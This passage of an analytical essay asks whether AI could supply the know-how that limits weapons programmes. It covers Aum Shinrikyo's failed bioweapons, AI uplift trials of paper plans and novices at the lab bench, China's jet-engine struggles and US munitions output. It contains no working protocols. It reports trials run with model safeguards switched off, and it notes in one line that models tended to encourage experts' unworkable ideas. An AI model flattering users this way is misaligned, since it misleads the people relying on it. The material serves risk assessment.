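A small group gets much less from this, because halving the visible size of an enrichment plant does not help people who cannot build one. Even a smaller plant would have to operate unnoticed on some government's territory. The main obstacles are the plant itself, a safe place to run it and the years it would take. Manpower may be a lesser obstacle, since the several hundred workers in the Nth Country estimate are near the upper limit of what counts as a small group here. The Khan network was perhaps the nearest thing to a private group with a nuclear industry, but it drew on technology from a Pakistani state programme, and its known customers were all governments.

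A group that obtained weapons material already made by a state would skip the stage that is hardest to hide, and AI could help with much of the remaining work. Looking back on his own experiment after the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought a terrorist group could build a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. AI could supply some of that technical skill. In the chance model, AI then raises the odds of completing the later steps while the odds of getting the material stay low, so the same theft becomes more dangerous as AI improves. Guarding existing stocks therefore becomes more valuable, even if AI never helps anyone enrich uranium.

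## Aum Shinrikyo, and trials of AI help at the laboratory bench

Governments can guard fissile material because so few organisations are able to make it. They have much less to guard in biology, because a small sample of an organism can be grown into a large one, and hospitals, universities and drug companies routinely buy the dual-use equipment for growing it. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 feature in the Hindustan Times, basic laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars online. By comparison, the Nth Country physicists estimated that their plutonium plant would cost roughly $60 million.

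Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism mostly accept that organisms and equipment are often within reach. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, do not dispute this, but they think that skill in handling pathogens is a greater barrier than getting hold of them. So in biology, unlike in nuclear work, sceptics and their opponents agree that some kind of know-how is the limiting factor, and they disagree about whether an AI model can supply it. This makes biology the best case for the argument that knowledge is the barrier, and the field where researchers have tested that argument most directly.

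### A rich cult that failed at biology

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, started as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, took the name Shoko Asahara and began to predict an apocalypse. At first he said he and his followers could prevent it, but he gradually came to teach that it was inevitable and that only they would survive. After the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions and won hardly any votes, he seems to have decided to bring the apocalypse about. By 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars to spend on weapons.

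Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because that was the one that had hurt people. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, but he worked on the early stages of the research, so his review is not independent.

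Between 1990 and 1993, Aum brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it hoped contained a deadly bacterial toxin, and later a smaller amount that it hoped would spread anthrax. It sprayed both around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally inhaled the liquids. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

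Part of this was ignorance. The cult began mass production before confirming that it was growing the right thing. Some members apparently knew that their anthrax strain was harmless and planned to make it lethal by genetic engineering, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond them. A competent microbiologist or a current AI model could have warned them.

The cult was also short of skill. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, but he had no practical feel for bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, when he presented the study, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

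The cult also ran its projects badly. Members tried the liquid on mice, which showed no ill effects. One man fell into a fermenting tank, nearly drowned and stayed healthy. The cult sprayed the liquid anyway. Asahara started and dropped programmes more or less on a whim, and his followers also spent time on earthquake machines and giant space mirrors. Better advice probably would not have helped much here, since Aum had already ignored evidence that its product did not work.

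Secrecy delayed the cult's work and probably kept it from getting good material. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police could trace a purchase. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. The biological work resumed only in 1992. The police had another chance to discover the weapons in 1993, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995.

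On 20 March 1995 Aum members released sarin, a nerve agent from the cult's chemical programme, in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). The chemical and biological programmes shared a leader, a source of money and the need to hide from the police, so bad management and secrecy cannot fully explain why the biological one did worse. Danzig's explanation was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas working with bacteria takes hands-on skill. The comparison is imperfect because different people ran the two programmes, and the chemical staff may simply have been better. Even the chemical programme achieved far less than the cult wanted.

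### Why both sides cite the case

*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography from the US National Defense University, notes that writers on both sides of the terrorism debate use Aum as evidence. Sceptics, it says, point to the trouble the cult had despite its resources. If a group with scientists, buildings and millions of dollars could not make one biological weapon work in several years, a few amateurs with a chatbot should not get far. Asahara himself came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

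Bleek calls Aum's failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had solved the problem that stopped it, another would have stopped it next. But he also thinks Aum failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task, and a later group might be more competent.

In the chance model from the first section, a group's odds depend heavily on the kind of help it gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group must get past four obstacles and has a one-in-ten chance at each, for an overall chance of one in 10,000. An expert who removes one obstacle raises that to one in 1,000. A general adviser who raises the chance at every obstacle to one in two raises it to one in 16. When a group has several separate reasons to fail, gaining one missing specialist therefore helps it much less than gaining a passable adviser on everything. AI models are closer to the general adviser. However,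 the calculation assumes that the adviser can help at every step, and advice probably could not have fixed Aum's leadership problem.

### Whether instructions can carry skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War biological programmes, doubts that AI would be much help even with the technical steps. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that people have predicted the end of expertise with every new biological technology since the 1980s. Her main evidence is Soviet. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent full protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make the weapon. The gaps in their knowledge closed only when a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years in all, including three years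 of experiments after the team arrived to fit the process to the local plant and conditions.

She argues from cases like this that a protocol leaves out whatever its writers did not know they were doing, and that some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any member and disappears when the team breaks up. She adds that making an agent is only the first stage, and that each later stage requires different skills and gives the product another chance to spoil. She also objects that people who need an AI model's help cannot tell when it is wrong. Lentzos and colleagues argue that these problems matter more in biology than in nuclear physics, because uranium has predictable properties, whereas living organisms change and respond to handling. Any biological programme therefore has to go through a long period of trial and error.

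Stepnogorsk is good evidence about large-scale production. The Soviet Union wanted a dependable weapon in quantity, and skill matters more for that than for a single crude device, as the nuclear cases also suggested. Still, the case is evidence that documents alone are not enough, even for staff with scientific training.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that critics use “tacit knowledge” to cover very different skills. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models know about biology. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to run a procedure in order and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.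 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is mainly concerned with only these last two skills. Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer organisms.

Most of those students had teachers, which weakens the comparison with a secret group. Jia and colleagues also assume that the simplest route to serious harm needs only foundational skills, and nobody can responsibly publish a test of that. But their scale makes the disagreement more precise. If a dangerous project needs only skills that take weeks to learn, a lack of laboratory experience offers little protection, with or without AI. If it needs skills that take years, the effect of AI depends on whether a model can substitute for an expert who has them.

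On written tests, models have been able to do this since early 2025. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Models can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and answer follow-up questions at any hour. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 hard troubleshooting questions, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with AI help, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The novices scored far below the models alone, though they may have used older models than the ones that scored highest. Even so, the gap fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices struggle to judge what a model gives them. Her point matters less as models improve, because there are fewer errors for novices to miss.

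### Trials of written plans

AI companies first tested uplift on paper because that is quicker and safer than laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's trial. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

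The participants with Claude wrote better plans, but the groups were so small that one or two unusually able people could noticeably shift an average. In an earlier round of testing, Anthropic found that even the best plan written with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Hindustan Times reports that by the end of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all strengthened their safety measures, because none could rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background.

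Anthropic later ran a test in which people with doctorates wrote protocols for complex virological experiments. Those who used its Opus and Mythos models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those who had only the internet, but every protocol still contained a critical error. The evaluators also noticed that the models tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas, a flaw that would have made them poor advisers to Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara.

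Grading a plan does little to test the obstacle sceptics care about most, which is the physical work of carrying it out. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests miss this work. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards. Answering the sceptics would require tests in which novices do real laboratory work.

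### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants. The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so the group had some background in science.

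The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the stages of building a virus from a genetic sequence, and the middle three formed the core series of steps. Participants got a goal for each task, an equipped laboratory and a stock list that included irrelevant items, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

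The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. At the start they included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as the organisers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, as outside forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
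| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, those who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Newspapers mostly reported the third row, which is the least informative because only nine people finished the core sequence. Luck in one or two cases could have changed the result. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The organisers had expected far more people to succeed when they chose the number of participants.

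Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it uses much more of the data. They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group.

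The effect varied between tasks in an unexpected way. Cell culture depends heavily on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The AI group did better at it and finished about six days sooner. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended regularly, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out the people who dropped out. DNA assembly, which starts with a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer, was the one task in which the AI group finished slightly behind. If the only obstacle were hands-on skill that words cannot convey, AI should have helped more with DNA assembly than with cell culture.

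Cell culture was also easier than expected for the group without AI, more than half of whom succeeded. This result supports Jia and colleagues' view that novices can pick up basic laboratory skills in weeks. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

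Some features of the trial make real projects look easier than they are. Participants did not have to find a building, buy equipment, obtain materials or hide anything, and they did the tasks as separate exercises instead of making one product from start to finish. The trial probably also understates what AI can do, because four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture and the group's only training in using the models was a four-hour course. However, participants who used the models more were no more successful, so there is no sign that the heaviest users had learned to use them more effectively.

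### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The original analysis of the DNA task seemed to support the tacit-knowledge view. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them apparently asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the intended product. It looked as though the models had given adequate advice and the novices had failed at the manual work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in a joint project by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that many of the 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones at the bench. Four more had chosen the right pieces but an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.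 Counting all 56, as the original analysis did, the success rate would be 21%.

If all 60 had begun with a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That figure is optimistic, because people who could not recognise a bad plan may also have been worse at laboratory work. But it suggests that the models' wrong answers caused many of the failures, and software companies can correct those answers even if users' laboratory skills do not improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

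SecureBio has argued publicly that people overrate the tacit-knowledge barrier, so it had a side in this debate. But the counts come from the participants' own notebooks, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the trial measured only manual skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly answer that the novices followed bad advice without noticing, as she had predicted. The two accounts of 2025 are nearly the same, but they lead to different expectations for 2026, because failures caused by bad advice become rarer as models improve and failures of manual skill may not.

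### Models since the trial

Current models are well ahead of those in the trial. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. They scored above every human expert on its written biology tests, and their results on longer practical tasks done by computer were strong but less conclusive. Anthropic assessed the abilities of its Claude Fable 5, also from 2026, and wrote that it outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious actor. Nobody has yet published a bench trial of comparable size with models of this generation. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, but its results do not appear to be out.

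AI agents still struggle to choose the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent that proposed a sensible alternative would lose marks. A one-sentence hint often corrected the agents, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Aum's scientists had a similar problem with their healthy mice, though their decision was far easier than most in drug discovery.

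The trials have also mostly tested novices, rather than the people more likely to succeed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI can help people trained in a neighbouring discipline fill gaps in their knowledge, and that specialists would gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Aum's chief biologist, a virologist trying to grow bacteria, belonged to the first group. He was used to laboratory work and could have judged at least some of a model's answers, so AI advice might have helped him more than any of the 153 novices. There is no published trial of such people at the bench. METR's account, by a senior author on the Active Site trial, says that studies of expert teams will be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. Money is less of a problem, since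 the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

Even if AI made novices much better at bench work, the danger would grow by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. The same group had just overestimated the trial's results, but a smaller rise in risk makes sense because bench work is only one stage. A group would still have to produce enough material, keep it stable and spread it without infecting itself, which Bleek considers a serious hurdle in its own right. Hindustan Times notes that no study has examined whether AI helps with sustained production, and that building parts of a weapon to find out would probably violate the Biological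 Weapons Convention. Analysts will have to keep relying on cases like Aum and Stepnogorsk to study those later stages.

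## China's jet engines: why copied designs were not enough

A lack of know-how can limit a superpower as well as a cult. China has had money, engineers, foreign engines to take apart and a lot of stolen data, yet its fighters relied on Russian engines for decades. Its experience is a good test of how much a state gains from having somebody else's design.

### Why a fighter engine is hard to make

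A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, whose spinning blades drive the compressor. Modern fighters use turbofans, which add a large fan at the front. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same weight, so engineers run the engine as hot as they can. Popular Science's *How does a jet engine work?* describes the engine as hot enough to melt its own insides. The blades survive only because of special alloys, protective coatings and cooling air. They also have to be light, strong and precisely made. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter where a spinning part passes close to its surroundings, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, *International Security*, 2019).

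Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and in great heat it tends to fail along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers therefore cast the blades that get hottest as single crystals, which have no boundaries. Aakash's blog post *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* explains that dozens of conditions have to stay within narrow limits during casting, and that a slight disturbance or impurity spoils the blade. He roughly estimates that 50% to 70% of the blades established makers cast are good, and that a newcomer's share would be far lower for years.

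Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine needs 100 good blades. A maker with a 60% success rate has to cast about 167, and one with a 15% success rate about 667. A rich state can afford the waste. Flawed blades that pass inspection are a worse problem. If one in every thousand blades that pass is flawed, the chance that an engine contains a flawed blade is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. To get that chance down to 1%, inspectors can let through only one flawed blade in every ten thousand they pass.

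Someone who takes a finished engine apart can measure the blades and analyse the alloy, but can't see how the furnace was run, how many blades failed or which flaws the inspectors learned to reject. These missing details are process knowledge, the knowledge of how to make a part reliably. Some of it is explicit, such as furnace settings that a company keeps secret, and some is tacit.

### From the Spey to the WS-15

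In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a British turbofan. People expected production to start in about ten years, but the line did not produce home-grown engines until 2013, according to *Powering Proliferation*, a brief by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the Washington think tank CSIS. Western arms embargoes after 1989 may explain some of the delay, although Britain still allowed some Spey exports for a time. The Spey deal is better evidence that a design is not enough than a failed theft would be, because the seller was willing and provided manufacturing support as well as the design.

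China began developing its own jet engine, the WS-10, in the mid-1980s. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) reports that the design may have started from the CFM56, an airliner engine China had bought from the United States. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that the WS-10 family also drew on technical documents for the AL-31, the Russian engine that powers the Su-27 fighter. From 1992 Russia helped more directly by licensing China to build the Su-27, supplying whole assembly lines and sending engineers to advise in the factories. China also bought AL-31s, four in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. These purchases let China build modern fighters while its own engine lagged, but made it dependent on Russia.

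China's early WS-10 engine reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours at one point, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's engine. A Russian manufacturer reportedly refused to sell China the source code for its engine control system, and China may have spent nearly twenty years writing its own. According to Gilli and Gilli, China spent about $22 billion on a domestic fighter engine between 2010 and 2015.

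Work on the more powerful WS-15, intended for the J-20 stealth fighter, began in the late 1990s. One engine exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said that engineers had still not found the main cause. In the online forum thread *Chinese Engine Development*, Orthan and SinoSoldier relay a South China Morning Post report that blamed quality control of the single-crystal blades. A forum summary is weak evidence, but *Китай направи пробив* ("China makes a breakthrough"), a later article in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, also identifies achieving consistent quality in blades and turbine discs as the main obstacle late in development.

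Official announcements have come well before production. In 2017, state television reported that a private Chinese company could mass-produce single-crystal blades (Quwa, *Private Chinese company reportedly capable of producing single-crystal turbine blades*, 2017). If it could, that did not quickly solve the WS-15's problems. In March 2023, an official of the state engine company said the WS-15 was ready for mass production (Kadidal and Narayanan, *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*). The first series-built J-20 with two WS-15s apparently flew nearly three years later, on 27 December 2025.

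There is good evidence that the WS-15 is now in production. The J-20's manufacturer published pictures of the jet in January 2026. According to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*, the exhausts are consistent with the WS-15, and the yellow primer is typical of a production or acceptance flight. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* says the engine may give the J-20 more thrust than the American F-22, but this is based on reported figures rather than independent measurements.

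Durability is harder to judge from photographs. A GE Aerospace executive told FlightGlobal that Chinese engines were improving but that American engines were still about ten times more reliable. GE competes with China's engine makers and supported the CSIS brief, so neither the executive nor the brief is a disinterested source. The published figures measure slightly different things, and none is specific to the WS-15.

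| Period | Source | Chinese engines | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Reports cited by Gilli and Gilli | 30 hours between overhauls | 400 hours for the Su-27's Russian engine |
| 2018 | Chinese state media | WS-10 service life raised from 800 to 1,500 hours | None |
| About 2022 | Holderness and colleagues | At best a quarter of the life of Western engines | Western engines |
| Mid-2020s | GE executive, in FlightGlobal | Hundreds of hours before an overhaul | Thousands for American engines |

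### The argument that complexity protects the leader

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying a weapon is cheaper than inventing one only if the imitator can use what it obtains and the inventor's knowledge spreads easily. Both conditions mostly held before the First World War. They argue that modern weapons are too complex for either to hold, which is why imitation has become so slow.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many parts means roughly a hundred times as many pairs that could interfere with each other. Most of these pairs never come into contact, but engineers still have to find the combinations that cause trouble. Knowledge of how they did this is spread across an organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, and a defector could describe only a fraction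 of what they knew.

An imitator also needs the right manufacturing equipment. Soviet spies obtained information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Gilli and Gilli mainly compare Imperial Germany with China. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and held back research on turbines. China had far more help. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of US stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia. Yet they judged that the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 after twenty years of work. They put the cost saving from copying at 14% to 20%, though the prices they quote imply 16% to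 30%.

They also cite a US Air Force study which estimated that restarting F-22 production, only six years after it ended, would cost about $10 billion. Some of that would presumably have paid for tooling and suppliers, so the figure doesn't measure lost knowledge alone, but it does suggest that having the drawings is far from enough to build the aircraft.

### The replies, and China's progress since

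Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepted much of this for the most advanced weapons. But in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he objected that much of the proliferation that worries governments involves easier technology, such as cruise missiles. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that advanced platforms leave almost no room for error. They wrote that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance per flight, a fleet making 10,000 flights a year would have about ten failures. This defends their argument about fighters well, but it doesn't answer Farley's point about missiles. Horowitz and Pasandideh also responded in International Security's *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

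China has narrowed the gap considerably since then. Its J-10, J-16, J-20 and J-35 fighters have switched to Chinese engines. A new carrier-based J-15T still had Russian engines in 2025, but UA.News' *China reportedly begins equipping carrier-based fighters with domestic engines* describes photographs from late 2026 that show a J-15T with Chinese ones. 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon* cites a RUSI estimate that China was building about 120 J-20s a year by 2025. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* concludes that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat in 2025 than in 2020.

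Gilli and Gilli had said that China might catch up, but not with a fraction of the usual time and money. They were right about the time. The WS-15 took over 25 years and reached production aircraft about twenty years after the F-22 entered service. But they were too pessimistic about China's prospects. They quoted an anonymous source who saw no fundamental solution to the WS-15's problems, and they expected barriers to remain massive even for the most advanced countries. The barriers were high, but China overcame them at least far enough to equip its own air force.

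India's experience shows that time alone is not enough to develop a fighter jet engine. *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (Chopra, 2026) notes that both countries started in the mid-1980s and that India is still nowhere near fielding an engine of its own.

### How much of the missing knowledge AI could supply

Holderness and colleagues conclude that China was short of technical knowledge rather than resources, so the case supports the physical-limit argument less than its furnaces and failed blades might suggest. They contrast China with Russia, where engine firms kept their knowledge after the Soviet collapse but lost production capability. Russia imported 80% to 90% of its machine tools from 2009 to 2019. China mainly lacked know-how that drawings did not contain. Its spies seem to have understood this, since one intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, tried to get Western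 specialists to speak to Chinese engineers as well as hand over data.

AI could supply some of that know-how, most clearly for the control software. China reportedly spent years writing its own, and a model might have saved many of those years. Engineers would still have had to check the software on real engines.

AI's usefulness in casting is more mixed. Thirty conditions with two settings each give 2³⁰ combinations, over a billion, which is too many to try. Statisticians have long been able to estimate each condition's separate effect from as few as 32 castings, provided the conditions do not affect one another. In a furnace they often do, so engineers need more castings and better guesses about which to try. An AI that analyzes temperature logs and X-ray images could improve those guesses and spot patterns that people miss. It might considerably reduce the number of spoiled blades, but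 people would still have to cast, cut open and inspect the rest.

AI helps least with endurance. A 30-hour engine test takes little more than a day, but a 4,000-hour test takes about 167 days without a break. Engineers can use harsher tests and run several engines side by side, but they may still wait months to learn whether a new coating was an improvement, and the wait grows as engines last longer. Simulation can reduce the number of test rounds if it is accurate. When engineers developed the American F/A-18 fighter, their computer methods failed to predict one important problem and were little help in solving it, so the manufacturer had to rely on extensive ground and flight tests.

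Gilli and Gilli took such cases to mean that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition. That judgement predates today's models, so it should carry little weight now. Their point about experience will hold for longer, because a model can't analyse a test that nobody has run. Established manufacturers have decades of furnace records and failed parts, so AI trained on such records may help them more than it helps newcomers. AI also makes the records more valuable to steal. A stolen archive of fifty terabytes is far too large for a team of engineers to read, but AI could search all of it and pick out what matters.

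### A small group's version of the problem

A small group that wanted to build a modern fighter engine would be in a much worse position than China was. It would need furnaces, coating and inspection equipment, and test stands that are hard to hide. The most complex machine tools come from a few countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, and Chinese aerospace firms were still importing them in the early 2020s. Restricting sales of these tools could therefore stop such a group, though not reliably, because they also have civilian uses. China could also buy Russian engines for decades while it learned, and could afford to keep paying for failures. AI might replace some of the specialists a small group lacks, but not the equipment or the years of testing.

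However, few small groups have any use for such an engine. It is hard to build largely because it must combine great power, low weight and long life, and a weapon that flies only once does not need the long life. The 30 hours that made the early WS-10 unsatisfactory in a fighter would be ample for a cruise missile. A skilled amateur can build a simple jet engine. The Drive's *Watch What Happens Inside a Transparent Jet Engine While It Runs* shows one that a YouTuber built, and the hardest part was apparently balancing the rotor. A model engine is far from a dependable missile engine, but a group can also buy small engines, and Ukrainian start-ups have built missiles around them.

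## Munitions factories: states that know how and still cannot produce quickly

China spent decades acquiring the process knowledge for a modern fighter engine. American munitions makers already had such knowledge for most of what their government ordered after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they had billions of dollars to spend, yet output of many weapons rose slowly. Only part of the evidence supports the conclusion that a small group, without their experience or government backing, would have no chance.

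An accident in Minden, Louisiana, had already shown how one small plant can hold up many weapons. An explosion there on 18 June 2021, reported by American Rifleman, hurt nobody, but the owner closed the plant, which was the only US producer of black powder. More than 300 types of American munition use a little black powder to ignite stronger explosives, and it has no substitute, according to The Week's *U.S. production of bullets, shells, and missiles sidelined by explosion*. The plant's new owner, Estes Energetics (2023), restarted production on 1 June 2023, nearly two years after the explosion.

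People still knew how to make black powder, which dates from ninth-century China. The rebuild cost only $5.3 million, of which the Pentagon paid $3.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Invests to Re-establish Domestic Production of Critical Propellant* (2022). Much of the delay was commercial, since the plant had a long record of accidents and did not change hands until January 2022. The new owner then had to make it safer. Meanwhile, ammunition makers used up reserves and imported powder, though Shalom (2026), in *The Primes Aren’t the Real Bottleneck in U.S. Weapons Production*, writes that they also had to delay deliveries. Shalom runs a defence supplier and acknowledges his commercial interest.

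### Targets and output since 2022

The US Army planned to raise its output of 155 mm howitzer shells from 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general found that output had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). An Army official confirmed in July that the figure was still current, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. Another official had given Congress a figure of 56,000 in February (Breaking Defense, 2026), but he may have been counting something other than finished shells.

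France also produces fewer shells than it wants to. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that French output has doubled since 2022, but the only French company able to make the shell bodies went into receivership in October 2026. In March 2023, the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it had delivered about half of them by the deadline.

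The table's missile figures come from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. They are for annual capacity, which may differ from deliveries. The tank-round figures come from UA.News' *US Army received only 1.5% of planned new tank rounds*.

| Munition | Starting point | Latest figure | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 155 mm shells | 14,000 a month in 2022 | 36,000 a month in mid-2026 | 100,000 a month by October 2025 |
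| French 155 mm shells | 30,000 a year in 2022 | 60,000 a year in November 2026 | 150,000 a year in 2029 |
| New US tank round | First deliveries planned for 2021 | 180 delivered in total by July 2026 | 11,947 in total by 2026 |
| Patriot PAC-3 interceptors | Under 300 a year in 2022 | About 600 a year | 2,000 a year by 2030 |
| THAAD interceptors | 96 a year | No deliveries forecast for 2026 | 400 a year |

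The largest failure in the shell programme was a new factory in Mesquite, Texas. The Army spent $469 million on it and expected 30,000 metal shell bodies a month. It opened in May 2024 with extensive automation and digital data capture. By March 2026 it had not made one body that met the specification, although the contractor had 20 years of experience with 155 mm shell bodies at another plant. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the inspector general's explanation that the contractor, to save time, had adapted machines meant for an older shell to make a newer one that is slightly longer and heavier.

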